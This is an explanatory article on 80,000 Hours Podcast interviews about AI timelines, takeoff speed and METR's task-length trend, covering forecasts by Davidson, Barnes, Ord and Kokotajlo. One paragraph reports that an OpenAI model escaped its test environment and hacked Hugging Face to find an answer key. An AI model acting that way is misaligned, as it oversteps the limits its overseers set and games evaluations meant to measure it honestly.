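# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI takeoff speeds, timelines and capability trends

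## The podcast, the four interviews and the terms they use

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about large global problems, and in recent years mostly about artificial intelligence. It belongs to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers and describes the episodes as "unusually in-depth conversations". Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, counted 338 episodes between 2017 and June 2026, with a median length of two hours and twenty minutes. 80,000 Hours publishes full transcripts, so anyone can check the exact wording of a guest's forecast.

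Rob Wiblin, an economist by training, has run the show from the start. Luisa Rodriguez, a former researcher at several charities and institutes, joined him as the second host. Neither is an AI specialist. Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025), in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, said they spend about a week preparing for each interview. Wiblin compared the job to a bowerbird's, because it involves collecting the best finds from specialists who have no time to read each other's work.

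By late 2025 the show had about 127,000 subscribers. Its team wrote in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that it wanted to inform people who must make decisions about AI without a technical background, and that it expected about 80% of episodes to focus on AI. Earlier in 2025, Wiblin said in his interview with Beth Barnes that policymakers had not grasped what was coming and that he hoped the show would help them "flip out suitably".

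Wiblin brings his own expectation of rapid progress to the interviews. He told Barnes he had been assuming that AI would begin runaway improvement of its own software within seven years, and that he would not be surprised if it took only two. Some listeners think the guest list leans the same way. One replied to the team's post urging them to invite François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, AI researchers who are more sceptical of today's language models, and praised Toby Ord's episode for questioning trends that others take for granted. Yet even Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he could not rule out world-changing AI within nine months. The show's forecasters do disagree, but their views cover a narrower range than opinion in the field as a whole.

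### The interviews and their dates

Between 2023 and 2025 four guests set out four different ways of judging how fast AI will advance.

Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had built an economic model in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Barnes founded and runs METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and has found that this length doubles at a fairly steady rate. Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, argues that each further gain in AI takes far more computing than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027* with colleagues there. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of any human.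 Ord and Kokotajlo both returned to the show in 2026.

| Guest | Host | Episode | Recording date | Publication date | Quantity forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Davidson | Rodriguez | #150 | not given | 5 May 2023 | Years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do 100% |
| Beth Barnes | Wiblin | #217 | 17 February 2025 | 2 June 2025 | Months for the length of task AI can complete to double |
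| Toby Ord | Wiblin | #219 | 23 May 2025 | 24 June 2025 | Computing needed for each further gain |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Rodriguez | #225 | 9 September 2025 | October 2025 | Date of AGI |
| Toby Ord | Wiblin | *Where AGI timelines go wrong* | 2 July 2026 | 6 August 2026 | Date of "transformative" AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Rodriguez | #253 | 27–28 July 2026 | 2026 | Date when AI does all AI research and development |

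The recording date matters more than the publication date for judging a forecast. Barnes spoke three and a half months before her episode came out. She warned Wiblin that the doubling-time result was "not yet published" and gave rough figures of about two hours for the length of tasks the best models could do and about six months for the doubling time. METR had released its paper by the time the episode appeared, and the show's summary in *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now* gave one hour and seven months instead. The delay is also long enough for the trend itself to change the figures, since task length that doubles every six months grows by about half in three and a half months.

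Wiblin opened the Davidson episode by regretting that the show had done only two episodes on AI in six months, which he blamed on the "substantial lag" between having the idea for an episode and releasing it. The delay was even longer for the hosts' own conversation about AGI, which they recorded in August 2023 and published in February 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) described the same problem. He had made a video about why experts had come to expect AGI later, but opinion swung back before he could publish it.

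In July 2026, between the two return interviews, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Wiblin interviewed Ord on 2 July and recorded his own timelines episode the next day, both before the hack. Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo at the end of the month, and they discussed the incident.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

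People who forecast AI use "timelines" to mean estimates of when AI will reach some level, usually AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do). In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Davidson defined "takeoff speed" as how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human-level intelligence. At the fast extreme, he imagined AI going from the intelligence of a mouse to well beyond the smartest human in three months, while at the slow extreme this would take decades.

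A forecaster can worry about short timelines without worrying about a fast takeoff, or the reverse. If AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work in 2049 and all of it in 2050, AGI arrives late but abruptly. If AI can do a fifth in 2027 and gradually takes on the rest by 2037, AGI arrives thirteen years sooner, but people have ten years to see it coming instead of one. Davidson thought the speed of takeoff directly affected the danger. With a few years at each stage, developers can notice bad behaviour and correct it. They have much less chance to do so if AI goes from notably below human level to superhuman within a year.

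Timelines and takeoff speed are not fully independent, though. If AI today can do only a small part of cognitive work and AGI is three years away, the takeoff cannot last ten years, so anyone with very short timelines must also expect a fairly fast takeoff.

A fast takeoff also need not involve a single leap. In an interview that Wiblin and Rodriguez excerpted, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, thought it unlikely that a company would stumble on one insight and suddenly have a superhuman machine. She expected a few intermediate systems between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and anything capable of taking over, with progress that would be "terrifyingly fast, but still fairly continuous".

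The forecast dates refer to different milestones. Davidson's end point was AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks, by which he meant anything a person could do remotely. That includes driving, because the hard part is deciding what the car should do. It also includes planning the order in which to carry boxes out of a house, but not carrying them. Ord's 2026 forecast was for "transformative" AI, a higher bar that he defined as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to, at a time when science and technology are moving at least twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo's latest date is for something that would probably come earlier. The summary of his view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* uses "AI takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research and development, which makes takeoff an event with its own date. Some of the difference between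 Ord's dates and Kokotajlo's therefore comes from their definitions.

Even the show's own notes do not keep AGI and superintelligence separate. In the post accompanying Kokotajlo's 2025 interview, Rodriguez gave 2029 as Kokotajlo's median (the year by which he put the chance at 50%) for superintelligence in one paragraph and for AGI in another. In Kokotajlo's scenario AGI comes first, and a forecast of takeoff speed is about the interval between the two.

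### Compute, pre-training and inference

All four guests talk about "compute", the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (Chip makers use FLOPS to mean operations per second, a measure of speed.) Davidson said in 2023 that some of the biggest language models had taken around 10²⁴ FLOP, or a million million million million operations, to train.

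Most of that went on pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model works through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. Developers now usually follow this with reinforcement learning, where they set the model problems and strengthen whatever behaviour led to right answers. Running the trained model is called inference. It also takes compute, but each use takes very little compared with training. Davidson guessed, without calculating it, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run something like a million copies of it at once.

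In the highlights of *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then gets to do the job. An employee with ten minutes to write a client report puts down whatever comes to mind. With 100 minutes, or 1,000, the same person can write a draft, criticise it, move things around and hand over only the final version. A company pays for the schooling once, but it pays for the working time on every task.

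Counting FLOP alone misses a good deal of progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer calculations. Davidson's answer was to count "effective compute", with the algorithms of 2020 as the fixed standard. Take a model that a company trains in 2025 using the methods of 2025. How much compute would the company have needed to get the same result if it had been stuck with the methods of 2020? That amount is the effective compute of the 2025 training run. As a formula:

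effective compute = compute used × how many times more efficient the algorithms are than those of 2020

If a company uses twice as much compute as the year before and its algorithms are also twice as good, its effective compute has gone up fourfold. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, training AGI would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the algorithms improve tenfold by 2025. A company would then need only 10²⁹ FLOP, and so a tenth of the hardware time, but the requirement in effective compute would still be 10³⁰.

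This is a useful way to put chips and algorithms on one scale, but nobody can measure it directly. It depends on a guess about how old algorithms would have performed at sizes nobody tried, and Davidson had to assume that a laboratory would get a few years to adapt them. In 2023, he also framed it around training runs. By the time Ord came on the show two years later, companies were getting many of their gains by using more compute at inference, which a measure of training compute leaves out. A model can now do much better than its training compute would suggest if users pay for a lot of thinking time.

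### What divides the guests

As AI gets better, AI systems take over more of the work of improving it, which adds to the total research effort. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out, and the next one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the research effort available. If each round takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it will take three-quarters as long, so progress accelerates. But if each round takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, so progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps multiplying.

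Research effort also depends on compute, not just the number of researchers. Wiblin passed on a listener's question about whether companies might automate all the labour in AI research and then find that compute had been the real bottleneck. Barnes agreed that compute is a key constraint and becomes more of one as AI replaces human researchers, since the automated researchers need chips to run on. But she saw plenty of ways for cheap labour to get more out of the same chips, such as rewriting code to run faster or stopping unpromising experiments early.

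The question between the four guests is whether the forces speeding AI up will outweigh the rising cost and difficulty of further gains. Davidson and Kokotajlo expect the added effort to do so, at least for long enough to carry AI well past human level within a few years. Ord thinks it probably won't, though he considers an explosion credible. Barnes's trend records how quickly AI has been improving while people still did most of the research, so it doesn't show what happens once they don't. Wiblin suggested to her that self-improvement might take off, or that the work might get harder so quickly that the whole process "kind of peters out".

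## Davidson and Kokotajlo: automated AI research will speed up progress

Davidson and Kokotajlo both expect AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at most other work, and expect progress to speed up once AI can do that research well. Davidson built a general model of the process, which anyone can rerun with their own guesses. Kokotajlo's team wrote a detailed scenario of one possible path, with dates.

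### Davidson's model

Davidson wanted to know how long it would take AI to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said he weights each task by what the world paid people to do it in 2020. If drivers earn $2 trillion a year, about 2% of world GDP, then automating all driving counts as 2%. He fixed the weights at 2020 because work becomes cheap once machines can do it. Farming, for example, fell from nearly the whole economy in 1500 to less than 5% now. If the weights changed every year, AI could take over almost everything and still count for only a small share of the economy.

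The model then needs a guess at the effective compute required for AGI. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a trillion times the compute of the largest training runs whose size developers had published. He took the figure from Bio Anchors, a colleague's report that bases its estimates on the amount of computation in brains and in evolution. By the time of the interview, GPT-4 had convinced him that the figure was too high.

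Davidson's next guess, the size of what he calls the "difficulty gap", matters most for takeoff speed. The gap is how many times as much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks as AI that can do 20%. He thought anything from 10 to 1,000,000 was plausible, with a median of about 3,000.

The argument for a small gap compares brain sizes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. If going from chimp to human is enough to cross the gap, a model three times larger might cross it too, and training one takes roughly ten times the compute because a larger model also needs more data. The argument for a large gap is that tasks differ in more than difficulty. Language models have seen millions of emails, but only its workers may know how to run a particular factory. Driving needs near-perfect reliability, while a programmer can check a draft of code before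 using it. Davidson gave these differences enough weight to reach an estimate of 3,000, but he called all the evidence limited, and the comparison with brains is especially loose.

How fast can developers cross the gap? Davidson gave three trends:

- Spending on the largest training runs had tripled each year.
- The price of compute had halved every two and a half years, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times more each year.
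- Algorithms had doubled in efficiency every 15 months, or about 1.7 times a year.

These multiply to about 7 times a year, though Davidson said 10. The difference comes from chips and algorithms, which together give 2.3 times a year on his figures, but he used 3 in conversation. He later added a note saying that the tenfold figure described AI as a whole over the previous decade, and that large language models had grown by more like 6 times a year.

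Finally, AI starts to help. If AI can do half the tasks involved in improving algorithms, the human researchers all move to the other half, which then gets twice as much of their time. If AI can do 90%, the researchers all work on the last tenth, and work goes ten times faster, at least in theory. In Davidson's model, chips and algorithms improved two to three times faster than before, averaged over the whole period from 20% to 100%. He thought this could raise the growth of effective compute from 10 times a year to about 30 times.

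The time needed is the logarithm of the difficulty gap divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. The first column below shows what happens if spending stops growing and AI gives no help, so only chips and algorithms improve, at the rates Davidson quoted.

| Difficulty gap | 2.3x a year | 7x a year | 10x a year | 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 years | 1.2 years | 1 year | 0.7 years |
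| 3,000 | 9.6 years | 4.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 years | 7.1 years | 6 years | 4.1 years |

Davidson's rounding makes little difference. If chips and algorithms start out improving by a factor of 2.3 a year and AI doubles or triples their pace, closing a 3,000-fold gap takes between 2.2 and 2.9 years.

A takeoff longer than ten years is much harder to get. Even with a gap of a million, growth would have to fall below a factor of 4 a year. With the median gap, it would have to fall below 2.2, which would require spending to stop growing and progress in chips or algorithms to slow. Davidson said this could happen if AGI turns out to be very hard, companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a training run, and chips reach physical limits. People who doubt that any amount of compute would produce AGI with something like today's methods should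 also expect a long wait, but they reject the model's main assumption.

Davidson gave a 50% chance that the step from 20% to 100% would take less than three years, a 20–25% chance that it would take less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. He thought AI would probably go from human level to clearly superhuman within another year, because the chips used to train AGI could immediately run 100 million copies of it. He also thought AGI was likely by 2040, because AI that was very profitable or good at AI research would probably arrive by 2030 and speed up the remaining progress.

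The model also gives reasons to expect a fast takeoff if timelines are short. If AGI is close, it can't need vastly more compute than today's systems, so the difficulty gap is probably small. Companies will also still have room to spend 10 or 100 times more on a training run. Davidson thought that if AGI arrived in the 2020s or early 2030s, as he believed many of the leading labs expected, takeoff would most likely last one or two years.

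*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, through better software alone. It could if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled software efficiency, which they consider plausible. In Davidson's 2023 model, much of the growth came from increased spending and more chips. If better software is enough, takeoff could be fast even if spending and the supply of chips stopped growing.

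### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario involving a leading American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers and runs in many copies. By September it has an AI that is better than the best human researchers, and it reaches superintelligence around the end of the year.

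Kokotajlo told Rodriguez on 80,000 Hours that the first automated researchers don't need to learn as efficiently as people. Early aeroplanes used far more energy than birds, but with enough fuel they could carry loads no bird could. In the same way, a company can spend $10 billion training AI to do one job well. If that job is AI research, the automated researchers can then find the missing methods, such as ways to learn on the job from little data.

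When the team published the scenario in April 2025, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". It has moved several times since, and so has the milestone:

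| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| September 2025 | AGI | 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably during 2027 |

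In September 2025 Kokotajlo attributed the delay partly to an improved model and partly to two results from METR. One was its measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete. The other was a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools while believing they were working faster. The trial relieved him, because if AI that could do hour-long tasks were already speeding up research by 25%, AI that could do month-long tasks would presumably speed it up much more.

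He also expected that within a couple of years companies would run short of money to keep multiplying their training compute. He thought the resulting slowdown was as likely to come first as the acceleration from automated AI research. Though he is known for short timelines, he gave a 30–40% chance that the current approach would peter out, and a 10–20% chance that AGI would take much longer than about ten years.

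The blogger titotal published the best-known critique of the scenario's timelines model in June 2025. In one of the model's curves, each doubling in task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4, and the infinite series adds up to 60 months. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks within five years, whether AI starts from tasks of an hour or a second. Titotal objected that there was little evidence for a curve that nearly determines the answer in advance.

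The team published a reply, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *AI Futures Project* page, and still thought the trend might accelerate. Kokotajlo argued to Rodriguez that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. A person who takes on a ten-year project hasn't practised on seven earlier ones, he reasoned, and an AI with all of those skills could do tasks of any length. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be.

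The team later partly conceded both points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation, and disagreement over the curve's shape leads to vastly different dates. The update added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

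By then the dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had assumed that an AI would need to manage three-year tasks with 80% reliability before it could replace a company's programmers, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut that to one year.

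When he returned to 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Kokotajlo said events were going roughly as he had expected. The growth in task length seemed to be accelerating as *AI 2027* had predicted, though METR's tests had become too easy to measure it well. He also pointed to revenue. AI that could do every job might earn $40 trillion a year, though its maker would be earning far less when it first built such a system. OpenAI's revenue had been tripling each year, which would bring it to that range in the early 2030s. Revenue is weaker evidence than task length, since a company can earn a great deal from AI that can't do research.

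### Whether compute will hold research back

A shortage of compute could hold AI research back even if labour became almost free. Davidson acknowledged this in 2023, saying that some of the recent progress in algorithms may have come from having more compute for experiments, and that this progress could slow down if compute stopped growing.

Barnes expected cheap labour to get more out of the same chips. As a made-up example, suppose half of all experiments are hopeless and a careful observer can spot them a tenth of the way through. Stopping them there would let a company run 1.8 times as many experiments. If its engineers also made the code run twice as fast, it could run 3.6 times as many. But each saving happens only once, so the automated researchers would have to keep finding new ones.

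The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, according to Alexander in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *AI 2027*. The team's one-year takeoff depends on many such modest gains compounding, and Ord doubts that self-improvement will work that well.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the team had reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

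All the authors now expect AI that can replace every human researcher at a leading company to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI would be speeding up research by only about a fifth. Others have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also found many sceptics.

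### Why the wider economy may change later

Davidson gave several reasons why companies would automate AI research before most other work. AI researchers understand their own work best, and they can use a new tool without finding customers for it. Much of the work is writing code, and language models have plenty of code to learn from. Doubling the output of an engineer who earns $500,000 a year is also worth far more than doubling that of most other workers.

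Kokotajlo added in July 2026 that AI research is unusually easy to check, because researchers can test whether a new method produces a better AI. Companies can also record thousands of employees and run hundreds of thousands of AI agents to produce training examples. This works well for a change that shows up in a quick test, but less well for an idea that shows results only after months of work or in a very large training run, because each attempt is expensive and examples are few.

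A small effect on the wider economy so far wouldn't count against either forecast, but it wouldn't support them either. Davidson's percentages describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it, and he predicted long delays in regulated industries and public-facing ones. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that most people would still be doing their jobs much as before when superintelligence appeared inside the AI companies.

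Davidson also thought there might be little economic warning of AGI, because businesses usually take decades to reorganise their work so that a simple machine can do part of it. If AGI comes sooner than that, the first AI to take over a fifth of an office job may be one that understands the whole job and can nearly do the rest.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations adopt even powerful technology slowly, so large economic effects will probably take decades.

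Kokotajlo agreed with Rodriguez that lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would hold things back "enormously", which is why building a robot economy takes a whole year in *AI 2027*. His team started from how fast American car factories switched to making bombers in the Second World War, when they faced many of the same obstacles, and guessed that superintelligent managers would be five times faster. Part of the argument was that Elon Musk builds companies perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That is very little evidence for such a specific number, and the estimate also depends on governments wanting the change as badly as they wanted bombers.

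## Barnes: the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling

Davidson and Kokotajlo had to guess how much of AI research a given system could take over. Barnes's organisation, METR, measures something close to that by finding how long a computer task can be before an AI is more likely to fail than succeed.

Barnes told 80,000 Hours that existing tests were little help with forecasting. Scores were rising quickly, but a model could excel at competition programming problems and still be no use for a simple job in her working day. People had the impression that each new model was more useful than the last, but nobody could turn that into a trend and predict where models would be in two years. She wanted a scale that meant something outside the field, so she chose the time a task takes a skilled person.

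### METR's method

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six are fragments of work that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours. For instance, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data files, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer scores all the tasks.

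The team hired programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. The team estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no timings.

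They then gave the tasks to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times per task, and marked each run as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted this curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon", h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of an hour and succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, which is a typical gap between the 50% and 80% lengths. On the same curve, it would succeed at 64% of half-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

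Results on an individual task are often much more clear-cut than that. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic scale. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

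The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong.

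Barnes thought longer tasks are harder for an AI because more steps mean more chances to get completely stuck. Training on long tasks also costs more and is less effective, because feedback given only at the end provides little information about which of many steps went wrong. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs that Kwa and colleagues read, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's later o1, only 2 had this problem, but in half the model gave up too early.

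### From two hours to a working year

Barnes told Wiblin that the horizon was roughly two hours and was doubling roughly every six months. She said the doubling time could be between three months and a year, depending on noise in the data and choices of method.

The episode summary's task length of one hour and doubling time of seven months match the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. Barnes's figure of two hours was too high for the models available when the episode was recorded, but nearly right when it came out in June, because o3 had been released in between. Her doubling time of six months is consistent with the paper's seven, which has a confidence interval of about five and a half to eight months.

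A working year is about 2,000 hours, a thousand times longer than two hours, and it takes ten doublings to get there.

| Doubling time | Time to go from 2 hours to 2,000 | Date, counting from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | August 2027 |
| 6 months | 5 years | February 2030 |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | December 2030 |
| 12 months | 10 years | February 2035 |

Starting from one hour adds only one more doubling. Barnes expected that in seven years models would be able to do work that would take someone "who is expert at all of the things" a year, and do it much faster. That requires a doubling only every eight and a half months, so she was leaving some room for the trend to slow down.

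The paper extrapolated to tasks that take a month of work (167 hours), partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. Its central estimate for when AI could complete such tasks was mid-2029. If the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the date would more likely fall in 2027, but the paper expressed little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven models.

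Barnes also agreed with Wiblin that self-improving AI within two years wouldn't be surprising, and she found a 1% chance of it within six to nine months "pretty plausible". The trend alone doesn't imply this, since at six months per doubling, two hours would become 32 in two years, which is less than a working week. Her argument depends more on the fact that a lot of software engineering is easy to check. She thought models might speed up AI research a great deal on those tasks alone, without ever managing a year-long project. She suggested counting self-improvement as under way once models supply 90% of the research effort. Given the stakes, she thought people should care about whether they could confidently rule it out, though she wasn't claiming that it would probably happen within two years.

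### What a measured hour is worth

Barnes warned that tasks a computer can score may be systematically easier for AI than ordinary work. An AI that can complete fifteen-minute tasks on METR's tests might manage only five-minute tasks when the tasks are more representative.

A correction like that matters less than it seems to if it stays constant. Dividing every horizon by three delays the trend by 1.6 doublings, or 11 months at the seven-month rate, and dividing by ten delays it by less than two years. But developers use reinforcement learning mostly on problems with checkable answers. If that makes models improve faster on tasks like METR's than on others, the gap will keep widening and the doubling time will also be wrong for real work.

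Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. They found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. This is mildly reassuring, but even the messy tasks were scored automatically.

METR measures task length by the time taken by contractors who are skilled but have never seen the project before. When the team tried some tasks from its own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times. An AI with a one-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced employee does in 3 to 12 minutes.

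The horizon also depends on the type of work. In a note on the graph's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

People also commonly misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an AI works unattended for two hours. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Another common mistake is to count solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, when a thousand people could split them up.

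Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Barnes said the best 1% of a model's attempts are far better than its typical attempt, so someone who tries twice and gives up may miss what it can do. Testers also tend to spend very little on each run, even though eight hours of a skilled research engineer's time costs thousands of dollars. Ord's objection that companies are buying much of the progress with higher spending applies here.

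Her example was KernelBench, a test of writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. The public results showed models making the code only 1% to 5% faster. After one METR researcher spent four weeks trying to improve these results, models could double the code's speed. Barnes put the cost at around $30 a task, compared with hundreds of dollars for a person. But this is close to an ideal case for repeated attempts, since a computer can time every kernel and keep the fastest, while a company that asks for a hundred research plans needs another way to find the good one.

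### The trend in 2026

Since the interview, the horizon has grown much faster than the seven-month trend predicted. Both predictions in the table start at one hour in March 2025.

| Model | METR's result | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 50 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
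| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | 7.2 hours | 32 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors. METR changed its tasks and corrected its method over time, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The latest result is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's report that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. By December 2026, the seven-month trend would give a horizon of about eight hours, and the four-month trend would give about 38 hours, close to a 40-hour working week.

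If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a month of work in mid-2027, two years before the paper's central estimate, and a year of work in mid-2028.

People who follow the graph closely also underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said this already looked much too conservative. A forum post from around the same time, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute and they could no longer scale it up so quickly. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth hadn't slowed by November.

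Exact horizons have become much harder to measure, though. METR expanded its task set in January 2026 but had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The original tasks could no longer measure the best models, and when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

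In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again with Barnes as a co-author, reported results from a new set of tasks. The set includes much longer tasks, which is why METR can report a horizon of a working week. But the human times for those tasks are estimates, and an expert's estimate for a month-long project could easily be off by a factor of two, so the working week is best read as a rough figure. The evidence that growth has sped up is stronger, because a factor of two is only one doubling, and the trend of doubling every four months is now more than two doublings ahead of the trend of doubling every seven months.

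Statisticians have also questioned whether equal steps on the graph are equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when leading models were passing through that range. It can't explain the later growth from about one hour to a week, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

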